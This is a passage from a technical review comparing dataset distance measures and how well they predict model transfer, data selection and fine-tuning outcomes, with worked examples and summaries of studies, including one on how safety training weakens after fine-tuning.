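Cosine distance did somewhat better in a study of hospital notes. In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) collected 2,955 sentences that mention a disease, from oncology, cardiology and pulmonology. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to decide whether the patient had the disease ("yes", "no" or "maybe"). They measured the distance between two datasets as the median cosine distance over all pairs of sentences.

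The study used seven training sets and seven test sets, each with one, two or three specialties. Across the 49 combinations, distance explained 35% of the variation in AUC for "yes", 30% for "no" and 0.3% for "maybe". The p-values for "yes" and "no" were below 0.0001, but they overstate the evidence because the combinations share sentences.

Individual results show how much the distance leaves unexplained:

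| Trained on | Tested on | Distance | AUC, "yes" | AUC, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | Cardiology | 0.241 | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| Cardiology | Pulmonology | 0.242 | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| Pulmonology | Oncology | 0.241 | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| Pulmonology | Pulmonology | 0.220 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| All three | Pulmonology | 0.235 | 95.0% | 97.6% |

The first three rows have almost the same distance but very different results. In the last two rows, the more distant training set gave the better model. The two sets were about the same size, so variety probably helped more than closeness. On every test set, average performance rose with the number of specialties in the training data.

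The median distance between two datasets also reflects the variety within each. Cardiology training sentences are 0.240 from one another, about as far as pulmonology sentences are from oncology sentences. One correction, similar to the one built into MMD, doubles the distance between two datasets and subtracts the distance within each. Over the nine pairs of single specialties, this strengthens the correlation with AUC from −0.67 to −0.76 for "yes" and from −0.65 to −0.78 for "no". Nine overlapping pairs are not enough to show that the correction would help elsewhere.

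Document type may also explain some of the results. The oncology test set contained only sentences from discharge summaries, and SciBERT's embeddings grouped notes by type more than by specialty. The apparently poor transfer to oncology may therefore be poor transfer to discharge summaries.

### Importance resampling

Developers of language models usually have far more text than they can use, so they need to choose passages from one huge collection. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, choose passages so that the selection as a whole resembles a target collection. Their method has four steps:

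1. List the words and bigrams in each passage, and use a fixed rule (a hash) to assign each one to one of 10,000 buckets. Unrelated n-grams sometimes share a bucket, but nobody has to store a vocabulary.
2. Measure how often each bucket occurs in the target and in the large collection.
3. Give each passage a weight, which is the probability of its n-grams under the target frequencies divided by their probability under the collection's frequencies.
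4. Draw passages at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

If *z*_j is the number of a passage's n-grams in bucket *j*, and *p*_j and *q*_j are the bucket's frequencies in the target and the collection, the weight is

*w* = Π (*p*_j / *q*_j)^(*z*_j)

Suppose "protein" is five times as common in the target as in the collection, "goal" is a tenth as common, and all other words are equally common in both. A passage that contains "protein" twice and "goal" once has a weight of 5 × 5 × 0.1 = 2.5, if bigrams are ignored.

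Because the ratios multiply, a passage's weight depends heavily on its length. If every n-gram is 1.1 times as common in the target, a passage with 100 n-grams has a weight of about 14,000, and one with 200 has a weight of about 190 million. Xie and colleagues used passages of equal length. Their method selected 100 million of the 1.6 billion passages in the Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

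In a test of importance resampling, RoBERTa, an existing language model, was trained on the selected text and then fine-tuned on eight tasks involving scientific papers, news or reviews. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 82.2% without the extra text, 82.6% with random passages, 83.5% with text that experts had chosen and 83.8% with text chosen by importance resampling.

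To check whether n-gram frequencies capture what matters, Xie and colleagues calculated how much closer each selection was to the target than a random one:

KL reduction = KL(target ‖ random) − KL(target ‖ selected)

Across eight ways of selecting text, average KL reduction had a correlation of 0.82 with average score. With eight points, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.97, and the scores span only 1.2 percentage points. Several of the methods are also variants of importance resampling. The result supports using KL reduction as a low-compute check on a selection method, as Xie and colleagues recommend.

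N-grams capture only superficial overlap, but a version of the method with neural features did no better. Drawing passages at random, which preserves more of the target's variety, worked better than taking those with the highest weights. When the target was Wikipedia and books, models trained from scratch on random draws averaged 82.3% on a set of language tasks, compared with 81.4% for models trained on the highest-weighted passages.

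### Comparing tasks or comparing training data

Xie and colleagues compared different training data on the same tasks. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) asked whether data similarity also explains why one model does better on some tasks than on others.

Accuracy fell with distance from the training data when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. In one experiment, a model trained mostly on English classified posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Its accuracy was highest on the English posts, which were closest to the training data, and fell as more of each post was translated.

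The next task was to predict whether each post had appeared before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the training data as before, but accuracy was no better than guessing. A distance between texts can't reflect how hard a task using them is.

Across the varied tasks of BIG-bench Lite, none of 30 correlations between similarity and performance was significant after correction for the number of tests. Judging by the p-values, the study used 16 tasks, so only a correlation above about 0.72 would have been significant, and the study could easily have missed moderate effects. But 25 of the 30 correlations were weaker than 0.3. The similarity measures didn't correlate significantly with one another either, so a task could be close to the training data by one measure and far from it by another.

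*LMD3* (2024) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation. Changing the training data is a more direct test because it keeps task difficulty constant.

### Training on text that resembles the test

Researchers at Apple ran that test on a large scale in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They embedded a sample of web documents and practice questions from a set of benchmarks, then ranked the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score was its best rank for any question. They trained a fast classifier to predict high scores and used it to select the top 10% of the whole web collection.

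The table shows the average performance of 7-billion-parameter models. Each model trained on the same amount of text from the same web collection, so only the selection of text differed.

| Text selected for | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General quality (an existing filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

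Training on text close to the ten benchmarks improved results on them but lowered results on the other 39. Over a range of model sizes, matching the ten benchmarks gave the same performance as existing quality filters with 35% to 55% of the computing power. Compared with no filtering, matching needed about a tenth of the computing power for one set of science questions, but more than half for a test of resolving pronouns.

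The similarity measure mattered more than the embedding model. In smaller experiments, scoring each document by its similarity to the closest question gave an average of 62.2, while scoring it by its mean similarity to all questions gave 58.2. A document can be useful for one question without resembling the rest. Most differences between embedding models were small. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that all the embeddings it tested were useful, and that averaging the vectors of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) was surprisingly competitive.

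The Apple study also trained a classifier to separate benchmark questions from web text. It was right 99.5% of the time, which corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 1.98 out of a maximum of 2. But selecting documents with this classifier gave an average of only 59.7, probably because it relied on obvious differences in format.

The best balance between similarity and variety depended on computing power. Keeping the closest 3% of the text worked best with little computing power, but the best share rose to about 30% with a thousand times as much. Strict filters also leave less text. Keeping a tenth of one web collection left 630 billion tokens, while developers commonly train on more than 15 trillion.

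*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also found that similarity matters more for small models. Midtraining trains a model on specialised text between its general training and its fine-tuning. It helped more when its tokens were closer to the fine-tuning data than the general training text was. The correlation was 0.869 for models with 70 million parameters and weaker for larger models.

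The pattern doesn't hold for chemical language models, which read molecules written as strings of characters. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) found that their performance was largely independent of how closely the test molecules resembled the training molecules, and that similarity between the training task and the final task didn't predict transfer.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

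In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ranked a pool of instructions paired with model answers by their distance from a few examples of a target task, then divided the ranking into ten bands. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older language model, on 500 examples from each band.

They repeated this with three representations. Distances between sentence embeddings and between the language model's internal features correlated weakly or inconsistently with the results. Distances between gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights, correlated strongly with the model's loss on all five tasks and with its test performance on four.

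However, a good correlation didn't guarantee the best choice of data. On four of the five tasks, the band of examples nearest by sentence embeddings gave better test performance than the band nearest by gradients. With newer models or a different pool of examples, gradient distances still predicted the loss but predicted test performance less reliably.

Nayak and colleagues also found that targeted selection usually beat random choice with 500 examples, but the advantage tended to shrink as the number rose to 10,000, and on some tasks random examples did as well or better. Cycling through the target examples and picking the closest match to each worked well when few examples were selected. Taking the candidates with the highest similarity to any target example often did worse, perhaps because they clustered around a few targets.

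They proved a bound on the target loss that includes the Wasserstein distance between the selected and target examples. Like the earlier bounds, it has other terms that can be large even when the distance is small. Selected examples may be close to the target but contain errors or contradict one another, and the pool may lack examples of the skills the task requires.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found that two fine-tuning datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another. A distance computed without the model can't reflect this difference. *TuneAhead* (2026) therefore predicts the outcome of fine-tuning from a description of the dataset and signals from the first steps of training.

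### How long safety training lasts

Fine-tuning a language model can weaken its trained tendency to decline harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data predicts how much of this tendency remains. They trained copies of a model on safety examples that were the most similar to the later data, the least similar, or randomly chosen, and then fine-tuned each copy on the later data.

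The later fine-tuning used two ordinary datasets, one of general instructions and one of conversation summaries. The 16 comparisons on these datasets varied the model, the amount of safety data and any extra protection. In all of them, the least similar safety data left the model with fewer harmful responses than the most similar, with gaps of 2 to 10 percentage points. When the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful, the gaps were often smaller, and in one comparison the order reversed.

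In the driving study by Westny and colleagues, forgetting increased with the distance between datasets, but here the closer data did more damage. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training is easier to overwrite when its examples cover a narrow range and are close to the later data. Some of the gap may have another cause, since the larger of the two models was already safer before fine-tuning when its safety data was dissimilar to the later data.

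The amount of safety data mattered at least as much. The smaller model learned from safety examples and was then fine-tuned on general instructions without extra protection. Afterward, it gave harmful responses to 44.7% of test prompts if it had learned from the 5,000 most similar safety examples, 39.7% if it had learned from the 5,000 least similar, and 32.3% if it had learned from all of the roughly 7,700.

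## What reordering, rescaling and removing data do to each measure

Suppose a camera at the junction records the speeds of four cars in the morning: 0, 0, 0 and 10 km/h. In the evening it records 0, 10, 10 and 10. Both sets contain the same two speeds in different proportions, and the measures disagree about how far apart the sets are:

- The Chamfer distance is 0, because every speed has an exact match in the other set.
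- The Wasserstein-1 distance is 5, because two of the four cars have to change by 10 km/h.
- The squared Fréchet distance is 25, because the averages are 2.5 and 7.5 and the spreads are equal.
- The proxy A-distance is 1. The best classifier guesses "morning" for 0 and "evening" for 10, which is wrong for two of the eight cars, an error of 0.25.

The table compares the morning speeds with several other sets. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, and joint factorisation uses a single part.

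| {0, 0, 0, 10} compared with | Chamfer | Wasserstein-1 | Fréchet | Proxy A-distance | MMD² | Joint factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 0, 0, 0} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 10, 10, 10} | 0 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| the same, with both sets multiplied by 10 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {0, 0, 0, 100} | 2,050 | 22.5 | 2,025 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| {0, 0, 10} | 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
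| {0, 0, 0} | 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Which set is nearer to the morning speeds depends on the measure. The evening speeds are closer by Chamfer distance, while {0, 0, 0} is closer by Wasserstein distance, proxy A-distance, MMD and joint factorisation. The two are equally far away by Fréchet distance. Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, since the sets are small enough to check the figures by hand.

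### Reordering points and features

Reordering the points changes none of the distances, and it doesn't change a trained model's accuracy either.

The effect of reordering features depends on whether it happens in both datasets or only one. Suppose each car has two features, its speed and the number of other cars nearby, and a dataset contains (30, 2) and (50, 4). Swapping the two columns in both source and target doesn't change the distances between points or the measures built on them. If only a copy of the dataset has its columns swapped, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the original and the copy rises from 0 to 52.3. A model trained on the original would do badly on the copy, because the speed column would now contain the number of nearby cars. The large distance correctly indicates a problem, but the solution is to restore the column order rather than look for another source.

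De Bie, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Based Invariant Deep Networks for Learning Meta-Features*, define a distance that ignores the order of the columns. Their permutation-invariant Wasserstein distance is

W̄₁(X, Y) = min W₁(σ(X), Y)

where σ reorders the columns of X in the same way for every point, and the minimum is over all possible orders. For the dataset with swapped columns, it is 0. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, as there are about 3.6 million orders for ten features and 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32. De Bie and colleagues use the distance in proofs. They show that if two datasets are close by this distance, their network's descriptions of the datasets are close as well.

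The network is meant to describe whole tables of data that may have nothing in common. In one test, it predicted which of two settings of a learning algorithm would do better on a given dataset. Ignoring column order is right for that purpose, because an algorithm such as nearest neighbours, trained separately on each table, is equally accurate whatever order the columns are in.

Reordering the features can change a trained model's predictions even when it leaves the distance between datasets unchanged. Suppose a house is 20 degrees indoors and 5 outdoors, while a cold store in summer is 5 indoors and 20 outdoors. The permutation-invariant distance between the two pairs of readings is zero, but a heating controller trained on the house would be useless in the cold store.

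### Renaming labels and categories

OTDD between a dataset and a copy with renamed labels is zero, as it was for the swapped cat and dog photographs, although a zero-shot model would get the renamed labels wrong. The distance defined by De Bie and colleagues is also zero if the labels are stored as one column per class, because it allows label columns to be reordered too.

Features can also be categories, such as a vehicle's fuel. If petrol is 1, diesel 2 and electric 3, a fleet of petrol cars is at Wasserstein distance 1 from a fleet of diesel cars. Swapping the codes for diesel and electric changes the distance to 2, although the cars are the same. Giving each category its own column of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding) avoids this, because petrol and diesel are then √2 apart under any numbering.

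Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, list three changes to tables that should not affect a comparison of real and generated data: reordering the variables, renumbering the categories and changing the units of a numerical variable. They require this only when the change applies to both datasets, and they stress that which changes are harmless depends on the subject. For photographs, they give small shifts and rotations as examples.

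### Two meanings of scale invariance

In the review by Stolte and colleagues, a measure is scale invariant if its value stays the same when both datasets are multiplied by the same number:

d(λX, λY) = d(X, Y)

Friedman and colleagues use the term for a different property, which is that a dataset is at distance zero from a rescaled copy of itself:

d(X, λX) = 0

A measure can stay the same when two datasets are rescaled together and still give a nonzero distance between a dataset and its own rescaled copy. The proxy A-distance between the morning and evening speeds stays at 1 when both are multiplied by 10, because only the classifier's threshold has to change, but it is 0.5 between the morning speeds and a copy multiplied by 10. The Wasserstein distance is affected by both kinds of rescaling. It rises from 5 to 50 when both sets are multiplied by 10, and it is 22.5 between the morning speeds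 and their rescaled copy.

Joint factorisation has both properties in this example because it first rescales the data. Without rescaling, the Chamfer distance between the morning speeds and the same speeds multiplied by 10 is 2,050.

The effect of rescaling on MMD depends on the bandwidth. In the table, MMD² rises from 0.20 to 0.50 because the speeds grow while the bandwidth stays at 10. With a bandwidth of 100, MMD² would stay at 0.20. A bandwidth set to the median distance between points scales with the data automatically.

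Rescaling both datasets is usually a change of units, so little should change if a developer converts both from km/h to m/s and retrains the model. Multiplying every feature by the same number also leaves the ranking of sources by Wasserstein, Chamfer or Fréchet distance unchanged, but changing the units of one feature can reverse it. Suppose cars at the target junction drive at 30 km/h with 20 metres to the next car. Cars in source A drive at 33 km/h with the same gap, and cars in source B drive at 30 km/h with a gap of 22 metres. Source A is at distance 3 from the target and source B is at distance 2. Converting speeds to metres per second reduces source A's distance to 0.83, making it the nearer source.

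Räisä and colleagues solve this by standardising the real and generated data with the same numbers. They subtract each variable's average in the real data and divide by its standard deviation in the real data. Standardising each dataset by its own average and standard deviation would remove differences that the distance is supposed to measure. For example, the Fréchet distance between the morning and evening speeds would fall from 25 to 0.

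Rescaling only one dataset is more serious. If the source is in km/h and the target in tenths of a km/h, a model trained on the source will treat a target speed of 30 km/h as 300 km/h. A distance of zero would hide this error, so it would be appropriate only if the model rescales each dataset before making predictions.

### Removing points

Removing one of the zeros from the morning speeds leaves {0, 0, 10}. The Chamfer distance to the original is 0, because every speed in each set still appears in the other. The Wasserstein distance is 0.83, because the share of moving cars has risen from a quarter to a third. Removing the only moving car instead gives a Chamfer distance of 25 and a Wasserstein distance of 2.5.

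Random removal and the loss of a whole group give increasingly different distances as datasets grow. With 3,000 waiting cars and 1,000 moving ones, removing 1,000 cars at random typically gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.03, since the proportions hardly change. Removing all the moving cars still gives 2.5. The small distance after random removal is a good guide to the effect on the model, which loses some training data but still has every kind of example. Random removal doesn't always give a small Fréchet distance on thousands of features, because small random subsets of real photographs can be far from the full set.

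When a whole class is missing from one dataset, the effect on a model depends on the direction of transfer. A model trained on waiting and moving cars can handle a target with only waiting cars, but a model trained only on waiting cars had no examples of moving ones. The Wasserstein distance is 2.5 in both directions, while the one-sided Chamfer distance is 0 from the reduced set to the full set and 25 from the full set to the reduced set.

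### Copying and reweighting

Copying every point the same number of times doesn't change their proportions, so the distance to the original dataset is zero. Training a model for one pass over a doubled dataset is much like training it for two passes over the original.

Duplicates can still inflate a proxy A-distance. Suppose two datasets are random samples from the same distribution, and every point in each appears twice. A developer holds out a random half of the points to test the classifier. Half the test points then have their duplicate in the training set, so a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies their dataset correctly and guesses for the rest. Its error is 25%, which gives a distance of 1 instead of 0. Keeping all copies of a point on the same side of the split prevents this.

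Copying only some of the points gives those points more weight. De Bie and colleagues argue for treating datasets as distributions partly because extra copies make a point more important in training.

Like the Chamfer distance, measures that compare only the regions two datasets occupy can miss a change in the share of data in each region. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test in which researchers gradually replaced a mixture of all ten handwritten digits with zeros. The Wasserstein and Fréchet distances rose steadily. Precision and recall compare only the occupied regions, so they cannot detect the change while the other digits still have any chance of appearing.

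*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) separates removal from reweighting more clearly. Its artificial data has ten clusters in 64 dimensions, and the test reduces the generated data to one cluster in two ways. When the clusters disappeared one at a time, recall fell gradually. When nine clusters became rarer together, recall did not fall until the remaining cluster held 90% of the points, and it dropped suddenly when the others were gone. A newer measure, coverage, fell gradually in both tests. It counts the real points that have at least one generated point nearby, so with enough generated points it would also stay high when clusters became rare but did not disappear.

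Whether reweighting affects a model's accuracy depends on how hard the examples are to classify. A model that always answers "waiting" is 75% accurate in the morning and 25% accurate in the evening. A model that correctly tells every moving car from a waiting one is 100% accurate at both times. Most models fall between these two, and the change in proportions affects them mainly on ambiguous cases.

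The next table shows the distance between a dataset and an altered copy of itself. Among these measures, only OTDD uses the labels.

| Change to the copy | Chamfer | Wasserstein, Fréchet, MMD, proxy A-distance | Joint factorisation | OTDD | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none once it is trained |
| Reorder the features | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | usually severe |
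| Rename the labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | severe without fine-tuning |
| Multiply all features by one number | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | above 0 | often severe, unless it rescales its inputs |
| Remove points at random | small | small | small | small | slight |
| Remove a class | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | severe if it trains on the copy |
| Duplicate every point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | slight |
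| Duplicate one class | 0 | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | varies, mainly on doubtful cases |

Reordering the features of both datasets in the same way leaves all these measures unchanged. Multiplying both datasets by the same number changes the Chamfer, Wasserstein, Fréchet and OTDD values, but not the proxy A-distance, as long as the classifier can adapt to the new scale.

### 118 methods and 22 criteria

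Stolte and colleagues judge 118 methods by 22 criteria, three of which are invariance to rotation, to a shift of both datasets and to a change of scale. Other criteria concern practical use, such as whether a method accepts datasets of different sizes, works with more variables than data points, or needs the user to choose settings. Others concern interpretation, such as whether the values have an upper limit. They report how much computation each method needs but don't score it, so the highest possible score is 21.

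The kernel measure of multi-sample dissimilarity (KMD) meets the most criteria, with 16. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the combined data and checks how often the linked points come from the same dataset. The energy statistic is next, with 14 and one more under some conditions. It doubles the average distance between the datasets and subtracts the average distance within each. For the morning and evening speeds, this gives 2 × 6.25 − 3.75 − 3.75 = 5. OTDD meets 11 criteria, and the Wasserstein distance and MMD meet nine each, not counting those they meet only with certain settings.

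About six of the 118 methods, including OTDD, treat a target variable (such as a class label) differently from the inputs.

The totals give every criterion the same weight, although users care about some criteria more than others. A team with labelled data needs a method that uses labels, but may not need one that can compare five datasets at once. Stolte and colleagues recognise this and offer an online tool that filters the methods by criterion. The review also doesn't measure how well any of the methods works.

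### 36 methods on simulated data

Their follow-up, *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026), compared 36 methods on artificial data with known differences between the datasets. They argue that earlier comparisons were rarely neutral, because most appeared in papers that proposed a new method. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Categorical Datasets* (2026) does the same for categorical data.

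Each simulated pair of datasets had 2, 10 or 50 variables and 50 to 1,000 points in total, split 50/50 or 20/80 between the two datasets. The data followed normal, heavy-tailed or skewed distributions. The two datasets differed in their averages, spreads, correlations or distribution shapes. In labelled data, the rule that produced the labels could differ instead.

Many of the methods are not statistical tests, so the researchers scored them all in the same way:

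1. Draw both datasets from the same distribution 500 times and compute the distance each time.
2. Find the value that only 5% of these distances exceed.
3. Draw the datasets from different distributions 500 times.
4. Count how often the distance exceeds the value from step 2.

If 300 of the 500 distances exceed it, the method's score is 60%. Stolte and colleagues then compared each score with the best method's score for the same difference.

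A 2010 test by Baringhaus and Franz came closest to the best method on average. It works like the energy statistic but applies a function to the distances first. A graph-based test by Zhang and Chen came second, and DISCO, another relative of the energy statistic, came third. The Baringhaus and Franz test meets only 12 of the review's criteria. KMD meets 16 but is not in any of the recommended combinations for two datasets.

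The Wasserstein distance ranked near the bottom, mainly because the software required datasets of equal size and missing results counted as the worst possible score. The distance itself doesn't require equal sizes. A nearest-neighbour classifier test, closely related to the proxy A-distance, did poorly even where it ran without problems.

No method was best for everything, so Stolte and colleagues derived rules for choosing one based on the number of variables, the number of points and the balance between the datasets. The rules are much simpler when the user knows what kind of difference to look for.

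| Difference | Method usually recommended | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | DISCO (with 2 or 10 variables) | compares distances between and within datasets |
| Spread | Ball divergence | compares how much of each dataset falls inside the same balls |
| Correlations | Song and Chen's test | counts links between nearby points, within and between datasets |
| Normal or heavy-tailed | Bahr's test | compares transformed distances |
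| Heavier tails, same spread | Baringhaus and Franz's test | compares transformed distances |
| Skewness and tails | FS test (with equal sizes) | checks whether clusters of points match the datasets |
| Labelling rule | OTDD, in faster approximate forms | matches labelled points |

Someone who doesn't know what to look for can use several methods together. Stolte and colleagues call a method acceptable in a scenario if its average shortfall from the best scores is within 0.1 of the smallest shortfall of any method. Baringhaus and Franz's test alone is acceptable in almost 70% of the two-dataset scenarios. A combination of four methods covers 90% of these scenarios, meaning that at least one of the four is acceptable in each. A combination of six covers 95%, and covering all of them takes ten. For comparing four datasets at once, two methods cover almost 90% of the scenarios and three cover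 95%. Stolte and Sauer's R package *DataSimilarity* provides the methods in a common form.

A scenario counts as covered if one of the chosen methods does nearly as well as the best method, even when the best does poorly, so covering 95% of the scenarios doesn't mean detecting 95% of the differences. For example, all the methods did badly on differences in how heavy the tails were, especially with small samples. Using several methods also raises the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. None of the ten methods that together cover every scenario uses labels, so the percentages evidently leave out scenarios in which only the labelling rule changed.

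No method did well in those scenarios. The labels came from a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into the probability of a positive label. The researchers reversed the signs of the weights, halved them or replaced them. OTDD was the best of the three methods that use labels, but its scores were generally low, especially for reversed and halved weights. Part of the reason may be that OTDD ignores label names, since reversing every weight has the same effect as swapping the two labels if the formula has no constant term.

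Stolte and colleagues conclude from these results that a user would do best to ignore the labels and choose a good method for comparing the inputs. That works only if the inputs change too. They did not test giving such a method the label as an extra variable. The method would then detect swapped labels, but someone would have to decide how much a change of label should count relative to a change in an input measured in, for example, km/h.

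### Detecting a difference and predicting transfer

The comparison didn't train models on one dataset and test them on another, so it measures detection, not transfer. The scoring also records only whether each distance is above or below the method's own threshold, which discards information needed to predict accuracy. Multiplying all the data by 10 would multiply both the Wasserstein distances and their threshold by 10, so the score would stay the same. But a line fitted to predict accuracy from distance before the rescaling would give absurd predictions after it.

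A rotation-invariant distance may detect a shift well without predicting its effect on a model, though the review counts this invariance in a method's favour. Suppose a source has 50 independent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one target, the first variable has shifted by 1. In another, all 50 have shifted by 0.14, which moves the mean the same total distance. A rotation turns one target into the other without changing the source, so both are equally far from the source under the energy statistic and every other rotation-invariant distance. A model that gives a positive answer whenever the first variable is above zero does so for 50% of the source, 84% of the target with the single large shift and 56% of the target with the 50 small ones.
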